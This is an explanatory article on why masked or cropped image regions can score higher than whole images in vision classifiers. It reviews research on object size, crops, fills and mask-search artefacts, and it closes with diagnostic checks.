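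Diffusion classifiers are an exception. They reuse an image generator to reconstruct the photograph from a noisy version, once for each class name, and choose the name with the smallest total error. The total covers all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a clear object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that the background contributed more error than the object in every condition that included a background. These classifiers have no class scores of the usual kind, so a part's excess over the whole image would have to be defined using the error.

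In ordinary classifiers, the background's influence also spreads to other positions inside the network. Wang and Lu ran each image with and without a cue, then replaced the features at the cue's position with those from the run without it, one layer at a time. This removed most of the cue's effect on the class score in early layers but little in late layers, because by then the effect had spread elsewhere, possibly including to positions on the object. A low local class score on the porcupine could therefore still be due to its surroundings.

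Unlike most of the other experiments, Wang and Lu's measured class scores. But they kept only the cues whose removal lowered the score by a set amount, so their sample leaves out every background that lowers the class's score. This work doesn't measure how often hiding an ordinary background, without a search for the best mask, raises the class score itself.

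## How enlarging a small object changes its score

If you crop a small porcupine out of a photograph and enlarge it to fill the network's input, a higher "porcupine" score could come entirely from the change in size, not from removing the surroundings. Masking the surroundings keeps the porcupine the same size, so if the score rises, replacing the surroundings raised it.

Most research on enlarging objects measures the effect on accuracy or probability, so it provides less evidence about the effect on the class score.

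### A 4% object on the feature grid

A square object that covers 4% of a 224-by-224 input is about 45 pixels wide and fills the area of about two cells in a ResNet's 7-by-7 grid. It could be the two-cell object from the earlier averaging example, whose cells scored 30 for the class while the 47 background cells scored −0.5. The table shows how enlarging different crops around the object changes the overall class score, assuming that local class scores stay the same.

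| Input | Width of the object | Object cells out of 49 | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 45 pixels | 2 | 0.74 |
| Crop twice as wide as the object | 112 pixels | 12 | 6.97 |
| Crop 1.25 times as wide as the object | 179 pixels | 31 | 18.80 |
| Tight crop | 224 pixels | 49 | 30 |

The crop can score higher than the full image even when no background cell has a negative score. If every background cell scored 0, the full image would score 1.22 and the crop in the second row would score 7.35. Masking the background with a fill that also scored 0 would leave the score at 1.22.

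In a real network, the local scores would change too. Filters respond to patterns of a certain size, and quills 2.5 times as wide may match them better or worse. Even if the match is worse, the object cells' scores in the second row could drop from 30 to about 4.6 before the crop scored lower than the full image.

This calculation doesn't apply to VGG16, which doesn't average over positions. But enlarging an object also spreads a detail from one grid position across several, which could help any network recognise it.

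### How much margin to keep

Karianakis, Dong and Soatto (2015), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Current Convolutional Architectures' Ability to Manage Nuisance Location*, cropped the ImageNet validation images to the labelled object's bounding box with margins of different widths, then enlarged the crops to the input size. The table gives the top-5 error, which is 100% minus the top-5 accuracy. The 25% margin is on a scale where 0% is the tight box and 100% is the whole image.

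| Input | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.96% | 13.24% |
| Tight box | 20.41% | 12.44% |
| Box with a 10-pixel margin | 17.65% | 10.30% |
| Box with a 25% margin | 15.08% | 8.37% |
| Average over eight margins from 0 to 70 pixels | 14.22% | 7.84% |

Both networks were most accurate on a single crop when it had a 25% margin, which removed more than a third of VGG16's errors. Human annotators drew the boxes, so nobody searched for the crop with the highest score. But the crops still had an advantage because they used the object's location, which an ordinary classifier doesn't have.

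Karianakis and colleagues interpret the result as a trade-off between useful context and clutter. But the object also shrinks as the margin grows, so the higher error on the whole image could be due to either the wider margin or the smaller object. In one control, they shrank each crop by the same factor as the whole image before enlarging it. This removes any extra detail the crop would keep from the original file, but the object still ends up bigger than in the whole image. They show the outcome only as curves, without numbers.

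When Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, masked everything outside the annotated boxes without enlarging the object, VGG16's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 63.8%, and ResNet-50's from 75.8% to 68.0%. By contrast, VGG16 did slightly better with a tight enlarged crop around the same kind of box than with the whole image. The two experiments used different accuracy measures and probably different VGG16 weights, so the size of the gap between their results means little. But the difference in direction suggests that enlarging the object, or the absence of a fill around it, makes up for the lost context.

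The tight box is also the least favourable crop in the table, which may partly explain why cropping to the object lowered accuracy in Volkov and colleagues' comparison.

### The same patch at two sizes

Leaving out the surroundings in both conditions isolates the effect of size more cleanly. Ouarti and Carmona (2018), in *Out of the Black Box*, cut patches out of greyscale photographs from 20 categories and showed each one either enlarged to the full input or at its own size on a black canvas. For the five networks trained on ImageNet, the patches were 56 pixels wide on a 224-pixel canvas, so they covered about 6% of its area.

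Enlarged patches had probabilities between 5% and 99%. At their original size, the same kind of patches averaged only 0.3% in VGG16 and 1.2% in a 152-layer ResNet, even in the best of 16 positions on the canvas.

The gap is large, but the comparison favours enlargement because Ouarti and Carmona searched four photographs per category for the patch with the highest probability when enlarged, but didn't search for patches that score well when small. The large black area may also distort the comparison by raising the scores of other classes. Without the class scores, we can't tell how far the score of the patch's own class fell.

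The patch's position also affected its score. A version of VGG16 classified one patch of a cat correctly with 99% confidence when it was enlarged. Without enlargement, the patch scored about 60% in the best position on the canvas and 0.015% in the worst. Enlarging a patch to fill the input also centres it, so a crop can change an object's position as well as its size and surroundings.

### Cropping the photographs in ImageNet-A

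*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to separating the effects of size and surroundings. Objects in the ImageNet-A photographs are often small and surrounded by clutter. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in 7,373 of these photographs.

Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on crops enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, then on crops at roughly the size the objects had in the uncropped input. In a separate experiment, they enlarged whole photographs to 800 by 600 pixels. Together, these tests give the model's accuracy in all four conditions.

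| | Object at about its old size | Object enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings kept | 0.00% | 3.91% |
| Surroundings cut away | 16.94% | 25.17% |

They conclude that removing the background accounts for most of the gain, from 0 to 16.94%, and enlargement for the rest. This probably overstates the effect of removing the background, because some objects in the "old size" condition were almost twice their old size. ResNet-50 only accepted certain input sizes, so they sorted the crops into five groups and stretched every crop in a group to the same size. An object 60 pixels wide, for example, became 112 pixels wide.

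The starting point of 0% is also artificial, because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Almost any change to the photographs or the network will therefore raise the accuracy. Taesiri and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe classifies 16.62% of the uncropped photographs correctly, about the same gain as Li and colleagues got from removing the background.

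Other networks are a fairer test, because the photographs weren't selected to target them directly. With enlarged crops, the accuracy of ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, rose from 5.85% to 34.80%. EfficientNet-B7 rose from 38.09% to 49.29%, even though Li and colleagues reduced its input from 600 to 400 pixels for the crops to limit the change in object size. So cropping helps on these photographs, but it helps the better network less.

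Enlarging the whole photograph helped much less than cropping. ResNeXt-101, for example, rose only from 5.85% to 7.43%. Dilution could explain this, because an object that covers 4% of a photograph still covers 4% of the grid after enlargement. But enlarging the photograph also keeps the object's surroundings, and Li and colleagues trained the networks for ten more rounds on the larger inputs, so the comparison doesn't prove that dilution is responsible.

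The best evidence that size affects the score comes from doubling the input size of crops that already excluded the object's surroundings. The first column gives the length of the object's longer side when the whole photograph is 224 pixels wide.

| Longer side of the object | Images | ResNet-50 at about the old size | ResNet-50 at double that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113–224 pixels | 2,140 | 11.92% | 13.83% |
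| 57–112 pixels | 2,213 | 23.77% | 30.95% |
| 29–56 pixels | 2,034 | 19.71% | 37.61% |
| 15–28 pixels | 868 | 7.60% | 27.53% |
| 14 pixels or less | 118 | 0.85% | 6.78% |

The 868 objects in the fourth row each cover at most 1.6% of the photograph. Doubling their size raised accuracy by 19.93 points, compared with 1.91 points for the largest objects. The crops in the fourth row were 28 pixels wide at the smaller size, so ResNet-50's last feature grid had a single position, and doubling the width gave the grid four positions.

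Both columns used the same network and photographs, and neither included the surroundings. But Li and colleagues seem to have resized the original crops each time, so the larger versions probably contained detail that the smaller ones had lost. Part of the gain may come from sharper pictures. A mask can't add this detail, because it keeps pixels from the photograph the network already received.

### The best of 324 zooms

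Taesiri and colleagues tested how often a classifier can correctly label a photograph from some enlarged part of it. They scaled the photograph's shorter side to one of 36 lengths between 10 and 1,024 pixels, divided the result into a 3-by-3 grid, and took a 224-pixel crop centred on each cell. They filled any part of a crop that fell outside the photograph with black. This gave 324 versions of each photograph. At the largest scale, a crop covers less than 5% of the picture.

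Taesiri and colleagues counted a photograph as correct if the network classified at least one of its 324 versions correctly. By this measure, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.75% to 96.78% for ResNet-50 and from 56.16% to 90.03% for AlexNet. They suggest that much of the progress since AlexNet may be due to networks getting better at picking out the right region, rather than to better features.

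The 96.78% is an upper bound, because choosing the right version requires the label. An image counts as correct if any of its 324 versions is classified correctly. With 1,000 classes, 324 independent random guesses would include the right answer about 28% of the time. A classifier does much better than random guessing, since its top candidates are usually a few similar classes, such as two dog breeds. A slightly different crop may change its answer from one breed to the other, even if the crop doesn't show the dog any better.

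To address this, Taesiri and colleagues picked the 36 most useful zooms and put chance accuracy with them at only 3.6%. AlexNet still reached 85.19%. But they chose these zooms by checking which ones gave the right answer on the same photographs, so the selection also used the labels. The 3.6% figure again assumes blind guessing, which is too weak a baseline for a trained classifier.

Their appendix has results for methods that don't use the label, shown in the first four rows of this table.

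| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard crop | 71.37% | 75.75% | 75.75% |
| Average over zoomed-in crops | 72.46% | 77.30% | 79.31% |
| Highest probability in any zoomed-in crop | 69.60% | 73.24% | 74.35% |
| Average over ten crops at the usual scale | 73.53% | 77.43% | 77.87% |
| Best of nine crops without zoom, label known | 83.08% | 86.39% | 85.12% |
| Best of 324 crops, label known | 95.30% | 96.78% | 97.19% |

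Averaging over zoomed-in crops raises ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.55 points, compared with 21 points when the label is known. For VGG16 and ResNet-50, averaging over ten ordinary crops works slightly better, so their small gain may come from averaging rather than zooming. For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, zooming improves accuracy beyond the effect of averaging.

All three networks are less accurate when the prediction is the class with the highest probability across all zoomed-in crops than when they classify a single standard crop. This is because a network often assigns a wrong class a higher probability on some small part of the image than it assigns the right class on any part. A high score for a small region therefore doesn't by itself indicate that the region shows the labelled object.

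The fifth row shows how much of the upper bound comes from being able to choose among crops. The photograph's shorter side is 224 pixels instead of the standard test's 256, so the object is slightly smaller. The nine crops differ only in position. In a square photograph, a corner crop keeps about 44% of the picture and fills the rest with black. Picking the best of the nine raises ResNet-50's accuracy by 10.6 points, half of the total gain, without enlarging anything.

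In the same study, Taesiri and colleagues tested backgrounds by covering the labelled objects' bounding boxes. ViT-B/32 classified 45.23% of these images correctly with the best zoom, compared with 13.38% with a single standard crop. However, the best of the 168 zooms was chosen using the label, and blind guessing would reach about 15% with that many attempts. The 45.23% and 13.38% figures use revised labels that accept several answers for some images, so a second labelled object may still have been visible. With the original labels, the figures were 39.70% and 9.72%.

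Using the same zoom for every image avoids relying on the correct label to choose one. Enlarging the centre of every ImageNet-A photograph raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Objects in that collection tend to be near the middle, so the zoom usually keeps them. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, the gain is measured from an artificial starting point, but all the ImageNet-trained networks improved. CLIP, which learned from images and captions, became less accurate as the zoom moved away from the standard scale in either direction. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP already focuses on the relevant region internally and needs some background to recognise an object.

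### Objects look larger in training than in testing

A network may do better on an enlarged object partly because the larger size is closer to the sizes it was trained on. Random resized cropping enlarges parts of the training photographs, whereas the standard test shows most of the photograph at once. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron et al., 2019) pointed out that the same object therefore tends to look larger in training than in testing.

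The mismatch is easy to estimate for a square photograph. If a training crop covers a share $a$ of its area, enlarging the crop to the input size makes everything in it $1/\sqrt{a}$ times as wide as it would be in the whole photograph. With $a$ spread evenly between 8% and 100%, the average enlargement is

$$\frac{1}{0.92}\int_{0.08}^{1}\frac{da}{\sqrt{a}} \approx 1.56.$$

The standard test scales the photograph to 256 pixels and crops the central 224, which enlarges objects by a factor of only 256/224, or 1.14. Objects are about 1.36 times as wide in training as in this test. To match the training size, the test input would have to be about 305 pixels wide instead of 224.

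The measured accuracies fit this well. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel inputs at several sizes.

| Test input | 128 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

Accuracy peaks between 288 and 320 pixels, then falls. Enlarging the whole input doesn't change the object's share of the grid, so reduced dilution can't explain the gain. Finer detail could explain part of it, but if detail were the only factor, accuracy should keep rising rather than fall below its starting value at 448 pixels. The larger grid also changes the statistics of the averaged features, which may contribute to the decline. Touvron and colleagues corrected for this change by slightly adjusting the network's weights.

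The gain of 1.4 points is an average over objects of all sizes. Enlargement could bring small objects closer to the sizes the network learned while moving large ones further from them, and these effects would partly cancel in the average. The mismatch between training and test sizes also depends on how the network was trained. A VGG16 trained only on crops from photographs scaled to 256 pixels would have seen objects at about the same size in training as in the standard test.

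### Why classes with small objects aren't much harder

The usual size of the objects in a class is only weakly related to how accurately classifiers recognise them. In 2014, the organisers of the ImageNet competition compared the average share of the image that the object fills in each of the 1,000 classes with the best accuracy of any competition entry from 2012 to 2014. The average share ranged from 1.5% for "swimming trunks" to 85.6% for "spider web". The correlation with accuracy was 0.14, so in a straight-line fit, object size accounts for about 2% of the differences in accuracy between classes.

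This doesn't contradict the cropping experiments. The correlation is across classes, which can be easy or hard for many reasons other than object size. For example, a spider web is large but thin, while some small objects have distinctive colours or typical surroundings. The cropping experiments compare the same object at two sizes, so the class stays the same.

Training also adapts a network to the typical size of objects in each class. Li and colleagues report that the average volleyball fills 12% of an ImageNet image and the average red fox 68%. Because many volleyballs in the training images are small, the network can learn to use the players and the net as cues too. A fox that fills only 12% of the image is unusual, so enlarging it may help more than enlarging a volleyball of the same size. A class average can't show this difference because it combines small foxes with large ones.

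The organisers' accuracy measure probably weakened the correlation further. They took the best result for each class from all entries, and 121 classes had already reached 100%, so among these, classes with larger objects could not score higher. Many entries also classified several crops of each image. The 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, used 144 crops at four scales, as Karianakis and colleagues note, so it had already enlarged many of the small objects.

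### Models that take images and text

Object size still matters in newer models that answer questions about pictures. *CIVET* (2025) found that every model it tested was usually less accurate on small objects. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) automatically selected a relevant region and gave two such models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, an enlarged crop of it along with the full picture, which kept the context that a tight crop would remove. Accuracy rose on questions about small details and stayed about the same on questions about larger objects. However, *InCue* (2026) reports that the same method gained only 1.0% with its official settings and became competitive only when the crop size and the network layer used to find the crop were tuned separately for each benchmark.

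## When the higher score comes from the mask or the search

A higher score can also come from how the optimiser picks the mask or from the fill that replaces the hidden pixels, neither of which has much to do with the porcupine or its surroundings.

### Picking the highest score

A network gives the same masked image the same score every time, so an excess isn't a measurement error. The mistake is to treat the score of one chosen mask as the score of the region it shows. Many masks show practically the same part of the porcupine, and their scores differ because their edges run differently. One can split the score of a mask $m$ into two parts:

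$$\Phi(m\otimes x) = g(R) + \varepsilon(m).$$

Here $g(R)$ is the average score of all masks that show the region $R$, and $\varepsilon(m)$ is the score of mask $m$ minus that average. For a mask picked at random, $\varepsilon$ is zero on average. For the highest-scoring mask, it is probably positive, because a larger $\varepsilon$ makes a mask more likely to score highest.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ varies across masks like independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 1,000 masks then scores about 3.2 points more than a typical one. If the full image scores 20 and a typical view of the region scores 18, the best mask will score about 21.2, which is 1.2 points above the full image, even though most views of the region score below it. A real optimiser follows the gradient instead of trying masks at random, so it can reach values of $\varepsilon$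 that random trials would almost never find.

The usual remedy in statistics is to choose on one set of data and measure on another. Here, that means scoring the chosen region again under conditions the search didn't use, such as another fill or a slightly shifted mask.

### Masks that exploit the network

An adversarial image contains changes that people barely notice but that alter the network's answer, and a mask can have the same effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for small regions whose removal would stop GoogLeNet from recognising a photograph. For a picture of a cup, the optimiser produced a mask with fine swirls along the rim. For another, it put sharp marks in the sky and left the pole it was supposed to remove. Images masked in this way almost never occur among natural photographs, so training does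 little to control how the network responds to them.

Fong and Vedaldi made three changes to prevent such masks. They shifted the image at random by up to three pixels during the search, so that the mask couldn't depend on exact alignment. They penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. They optimised a mask of 28 by 28 values, then enlarged and blurred it, which leaves 784 adjustable numbers instead of 50,176. They preferred blur as the fill because a constant colour or noise creates sharper contrasts for the optimiser to exploit.

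Fong and Vedaldi don't report how many artefacts remained. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, also penalised abrupt changes and optimised a coarse mask of 56 by 56 values, but still saw artefacts with grey, blurred and random fills. Their mask was finer than Fong and Vedaldi's, so the result doesn't test a mask that coarse, but it suggests that smoothness reduces the problem without removing it.

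Chang and colleagues found fewer artefacts when they searched for a region to keep than when they searched for one to delete. They suspect deletion is more prone to artefacts because raising the score of any of the other 999 classes is enough to lower the probability of the right one. That argument depends on competition between classes, so it doesn't make artefacts less likely in the porcupine result, which is a class score.

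In *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, Fong and Vedaldi warn that when the class already scores low on an image, it may be hard to amplify the little evidence there is with a mask without introducing artefacts. A large increase over the whole image's score is therefore most suspect when that score was low. Yet a distracting background would probably do the most harm in these same images.

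A probability can also rise when nobody has searched for a rise. In one photograph of a truck, Fong and Vedaldi masked a box-shaped area around the back bumper, and the probability of the truck class went up from 0.717 to 0.850. They had chosen that area because another saliency method rated the bumper as important, so they expected a fall, and the selection effect can hardly explain the rise. However, this is a single example from a comparison meant to show that their own method was better, and they reported only the probability.

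### What each fill adds

Blacked-out areas of an image can still affect the class scores, even though their original pixel values are zero. Networks usually receive images shifted so that zero stands for the average colour, which makes black a non-zero input. Their layers also add constants, so even a flat area, such as a patch of empty sky, produces features that contribute to the scores.

| Fill | What remains of the hidden part | What the fill adds |
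|---|---|---|
| Black | nothing | a dark area, often with a strong edge |
| Grey or average colour | nothing | a flat area, usually with a weaker edge |
| Noise | nothing | fine texture |
| Blur | broad colours and layout | a smooth area with little contrast |
| Generated content | nothing directly | new scenery that fits the retained pixels |

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested how covering parts of 10,000 validation images with black squares, each 16 pixels wide, affected a ResNet-50's predictions. When a random half of each image was covered, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with a quarter covered, the new predictions had little to do with the original ones. The predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were covered first, so lost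 evidence is unlikely to be the main reason.

For most classes, this bias makes a part less likely to score higher than the whole image, because black squares push the network towards "maze" rather than the right class, such as "porcupine". For a photograph of a maze, though, the squares could raise the score of the right class. The effect is probably weaker for smooth masks, because they create fewer edges. Covering half of a 224-pixel image with random squares makes about 2,900 pixels of edge, compared with about 560 for a single disc of the same area.

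Jain and colleagues also avoided the need for a fill by leaving the hidden patches out of a vision transformer's input. As more patches were hidden, the transformer's original prediction lasted much longer than the ResNet-50's, and when it changed, the new class was usually related to the original. Retraining the ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out also reduced the bias, which suggests that much of it comes from unfamiliar inputs.

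If part of an image scores higher than the whole when the other patches are left out, the higher score can't come from a fill. It could still come from weaker dilution, as it could when an image is cropped without being enlarged.

The fill also affects which region a search selects. LIME rates parts of an image by hiding them in many combinations, and Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For the ResNet-50, the parts rated highest with different colours agreed hardly more than random selections would.

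Chang and colleagues compared three simple fills (average colour, blur and random colours) with three that use the retained pixels. One of these averages nearby retained pixels, and the other two are neural networks trained to complete images. On 1,971 ImageNet photographs, the more powerful network gave masks with the smallest share outside the object's bounding box. They use that share to measure artefacts, but the measure is indirect because real evidence can also lie outside the box, such as the anglers' fingers in photographs of tench.

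Generated content isn't neutral either. A generator that receives the head of a duck may well add water or even a body. Chang and colleagues define the ideal version of this approach as an average over everything that could plausibly fill the gap:

$$p(c\mid x_R) = \mathbb{E}_{x_B\sim p(x_B\mid x_R)}\big[\,p(c\mid x_R, x_B)\,\big],$$

where $x_R$ stands for the retained pixels and $x_B$ for the hidden ones.

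Even this ideal fill would produce excesses. Suppose a network gives "porcupine" between 60% and 95% for the same region, depending on its surroundings, and 85% on average. If the real surroundings in a photograph bring the score to 70%, the region has an excess of 15 points without any artefact, because these surroundings are less favourable than average. If researchers chose the region without looking at the surroundings, excesses and shortfalls would cancel out over many photographs. An average excess would therefore have to come from the choice of region or from an imperfect fill.

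### The same mask on grey and on blur

SEAMS, the method that Trędowicz and colleagues published in July 2026, uses a mixed fill to make cheating harder. During the search, the network receives

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + d\,x_{\text{dist}} + b\,x_{\text{blur}}, \qquad m+d+b=1.$$

The distractor $x_{\text{dist}}$ is a heavily rotated, stretched, swirled and recoloured copy of the same photograph, with some parts covered. The search uses four new distractors at every step and randomly crops, rotates and recolours the combined image. A mask that depends on one exact arrangement of pixels should therefore do badly.

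Most of the fill is blur, because the distractor's share $d$ can't exceed the share of the image that the mask may keep. That limit starts at 25%, but in a test of a small vision transformer on ten photographs, it fell to an average of 1.7% by the end. At that point, at least 98% of the fill in the hidden areas was blur.

Trędowicz and colleagues scored these finished masks on two fills. The retained pixels are the same in both columns.

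| Photograph | Probability on grey | Probability on blur |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 68% | 93% |
| Spaniel | 34% | 93% |
| Coucal (a bird) | 26% | 100% |
| Carousel | 97% | 97% |

The coucal's region looks unimpressive on a grey background but perfect on a blurred one, so someone who tried only one background would miss the difference. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the gap to the colours and layout that survive the blur, but the flat grey area may also disturb the network. Scoring the fully blurred photograph would help to distinguish these explanations. An excess on a blurred background, like the porcupine's, has the same ambiguity.

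### A mask that turns web into spider

A fill can even add evidence for the object it hides. ResNet-50 detected "garden spider" in background cells more often when the object in photographs of that class was covered. Karjauv examined one of these photographs in which "spider web" was originally the top class for cells on the web and "garden spider" was the top class for cells on the animal. After the spider was covered, the top class for several nearby web cells changed to "garden spider".

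In this photograph, at least, the mask itself seems to cause the change to "garden spider". To test whether the web was instead acting as a cue for the missing animal, Karjauv used an image generator to replace the spider with more web. The cells then correctly ranked "spider web" first. But when Karjauv put the same mask on this spiderless picture, some of them switched to "garden spider" again. A mask of another colour had the same effect.

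Karjauv leaves open why this happens. The receptive fields of nearby cells include the mask's artificial edge, but that doesn't explain why the edge should favour spiders. The ranking also doesn't show whether the local score for "garden spider" rose or the one for "spider web" fell. The network labelled the whole image "garden spider" with and without the mask, so the change isn't visible in the final label.

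Covering the object raised the share of garden spider photographs with at least one such background cell from 33.3% to 66.7%. For the jacamar, a tropical bird, the share rose from 33.3% to 71.8%. Both classes come from a list of the 20 largest increases among 1,000 classes, with at most 50 images each, so selection probably inflates these figures. Over all classes, covering the object lowered the share.

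If an edge can raise the local class score of a web cell, it could do the same for a cell on a porcupine left in the image. In a network with global average pooling, that rise would help the part score higher than the whole image, just as a better fill would.

### Shifting the region by one pixel

A high score at one mask is more convincing if neighbouring masks score about the same. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how stable recognition is by classifying every square crop of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs. They then checked whether moving each square by one pixel, or making it two pixels narrower, changed the answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five classes.

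When the square crops were a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, and so covered at most 4% of its area, almost 8% of them were fragile for a ResNet, meaning that at least one of the possible two-pixel trims changed the result. For about one crop in 250, every such trim changed it. When the crops were four fifths as wide as the shorter side, almost 2% were still fragile. Results changed from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong.

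Enlarging the crops to the network's input size could have caused this, so Srivastava and colleagues repeated the test with 224-pixel squares that needed no resizing, and got the same results. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, wider max pooling made a network almost insensitive to where an object lay on a black canvas, but hardly reduced its sensitivity to shifts of the visible region. Shifting the region changes its content as well as its position, because it loses a strip of pixels on one side and gains one on the other.

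These figures are for ordinary crops, most of which were stable, and may not hold for a mask that an optimiser has selected. If the score has narrow peaks, the search will tend to end on one of them, and even a tiny shift could then remove the excess. The soft edges of Fong and colleagues' masks should make this less likely than the hard edges of a crop. However, when two classes are nearly tied, a tiny change in scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so fragile answers don't prove that the class scores have high peaks.

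### Pixels that mean nothing to people

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues give the clearest example of a search that produces higher scores. Using networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels, they replaced an image's pixels one by one with the average colour, each time choosing the pixel whose loss least reduced the network's confidence in its answer. They stopped when 5% of the pixels, or about 51, remained. People can't make out an object in the scattered dots that are left.

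Over the whole test set, the average probability of the predicted class was higher for the dots than for the complete images, by 3.5 percentage points for a 20-layer ResNet, 1.6 for an 18-layer one and 1.2 for VGG16. These masks did not need a smooth shape, so the search had far more freedom than it did with the porcupine.

Some of the pattern came from the search procedure. The dots for the 20-layer ResNet clustered along the bottom edge of the image. Carter and colleagues traced this to how their program broke ties between pixels that mattered equally.

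The dots are unaltered pixels from real photographs, and Carter and colleagues argue that they carry valid statistical signals in the dataset and are not merely adversarial. As evidence, they trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training image and tested them on the selected 5% of each test image. Accuracy was nearly as high as with complete images, and much higher than with random pixels. They got a similar result on ImageNet with 10% of the pixels.

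This shows that the dots contain information about the class, but not where that information comes from. The first network used the whole test image to choose which pixels to keep, so their positions could reveal its prediction even if their colours revealed nothing. With only ten classes, a slight regularity in the arrangement of 51 dots would be enough. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class to avoid giving away the true label, but the prediction is usually the true label. Random pixels can't rule this out because their positions don't depend on the image. A better control would be to train a network on the positions alone, with every retained pixel in the same colour.

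The results on other networks also count against their interpretation. An 18-layer ResNet classified the dots selected for it with 94.8% accuracy. On the same dots, a second network with the same architecture and training data but a different random start reached only 25.8%, and two other architectures reached 29.2% and 27.5%. Guessing would give 10%. If the dots were signals that networks generally learn from complete images, the second network should have done much better. The rise in confidence seems to depend mostly on fitting the dots to one network, though Carter and colleagues may be right to conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns and that each network learns its own.

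SEAMS masks transfer much better. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels in 100 ImageNet photographs and filled in the rest with noisy interpolation.

| How the pixels were chosen | Probability in a small vision transformer | Probability in a small ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS, fitted to the transformer | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS, fitted to the ConvNeXt | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Scattered at random | 51.6% | 43.9% |
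| A box in the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |

The masks lose only 5 to 7 points on the network that took no part in the search. Random pixels also do surprisingly well, because interpolating between evenly scattered points restores a rough version of the whole photograph. The masks beat random pixels by about 9 or 10 points on that network, so part of their good transfer may also come from the interpolated fill.

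Longer searches didn't improve the result either. On another set of 100 photographs, SEAMS masks reached 79.6% after 50 steps but only 73.1% after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer searches produce sparser masks, which leave much of the 10% poorly ranked. Overfitting to the fill used in the search could also have contributed.

The same study contains an excess, although SEAMS isn't designed to find them. When Trędowicz and colleagues first replaced the pixels that other saliency methods had marked as counting against the class, the average probability rose above that of the complete image. They attribute this to the removal of counter-evidence. But these methods rate individual pixels, and changing those pixels could also act like a mild adversarial attack.

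### Checks that separate the causes

A few extra runs of the network can narrow down where an excess comes from.

| Check | If the excess holds up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same mask with several fills | No single fill is responsible | The original fill helped the class |
| Shift the mask by a few pixels | The region scores high from many similar views | The search found a narrow peak |
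| Compare with random masks of equal area | Only the chosen region beats the full image, so its position matters | Random masks beat it too, so the fill or the hiding of almost any part raises the score |
| Score the region with a second network | Fitting to one network isn't the explanation | The mask is an artefact, or the second network uses other evidence |
| Place the region on unrelated backgrounds | The original surroundings lower the score | The fill was unusually favourable |

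The random masks should have the same shape as the chosen one because, as the SEAMS results show, scattered pixels and a compact box of the same area can differ by almost 40 points. It is also fair to shift the full image by a few pixels and compare the two averages, since the full image's score can be high or low by chance too.

If the part also scores higher than the whole image on a second network, that is stronger evidence than if it doesn't, because networks often use different parts of the same object. The most informative second network has the same architecture and training data but a different random initialization. If the part doesn't score higher than the whole image on that network, a general property of the object or its background is unlikely to be the cause of the original result.

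Reporting both the class score and the probability shows whether competing classes affected the result. If both rise, the region has gained evidence for its class, or the fill has added some. If only one rises, the mask has changed the scores of competing classes, as in the mouse and keyboard example.

Placing the region on unrelated backgrounds is the most demanding check, because those backgrounds often contain distractions too. Suppose the porcupine's region scores 17 on its own blurred background and the full photograph scores 14. If the region averages 16 on fifty other scenes, the original surroundings are unusually bad for the "porcupine" score. If it averages 12, the original surroundings are better than most, and we need to explain why the blur raises the score.
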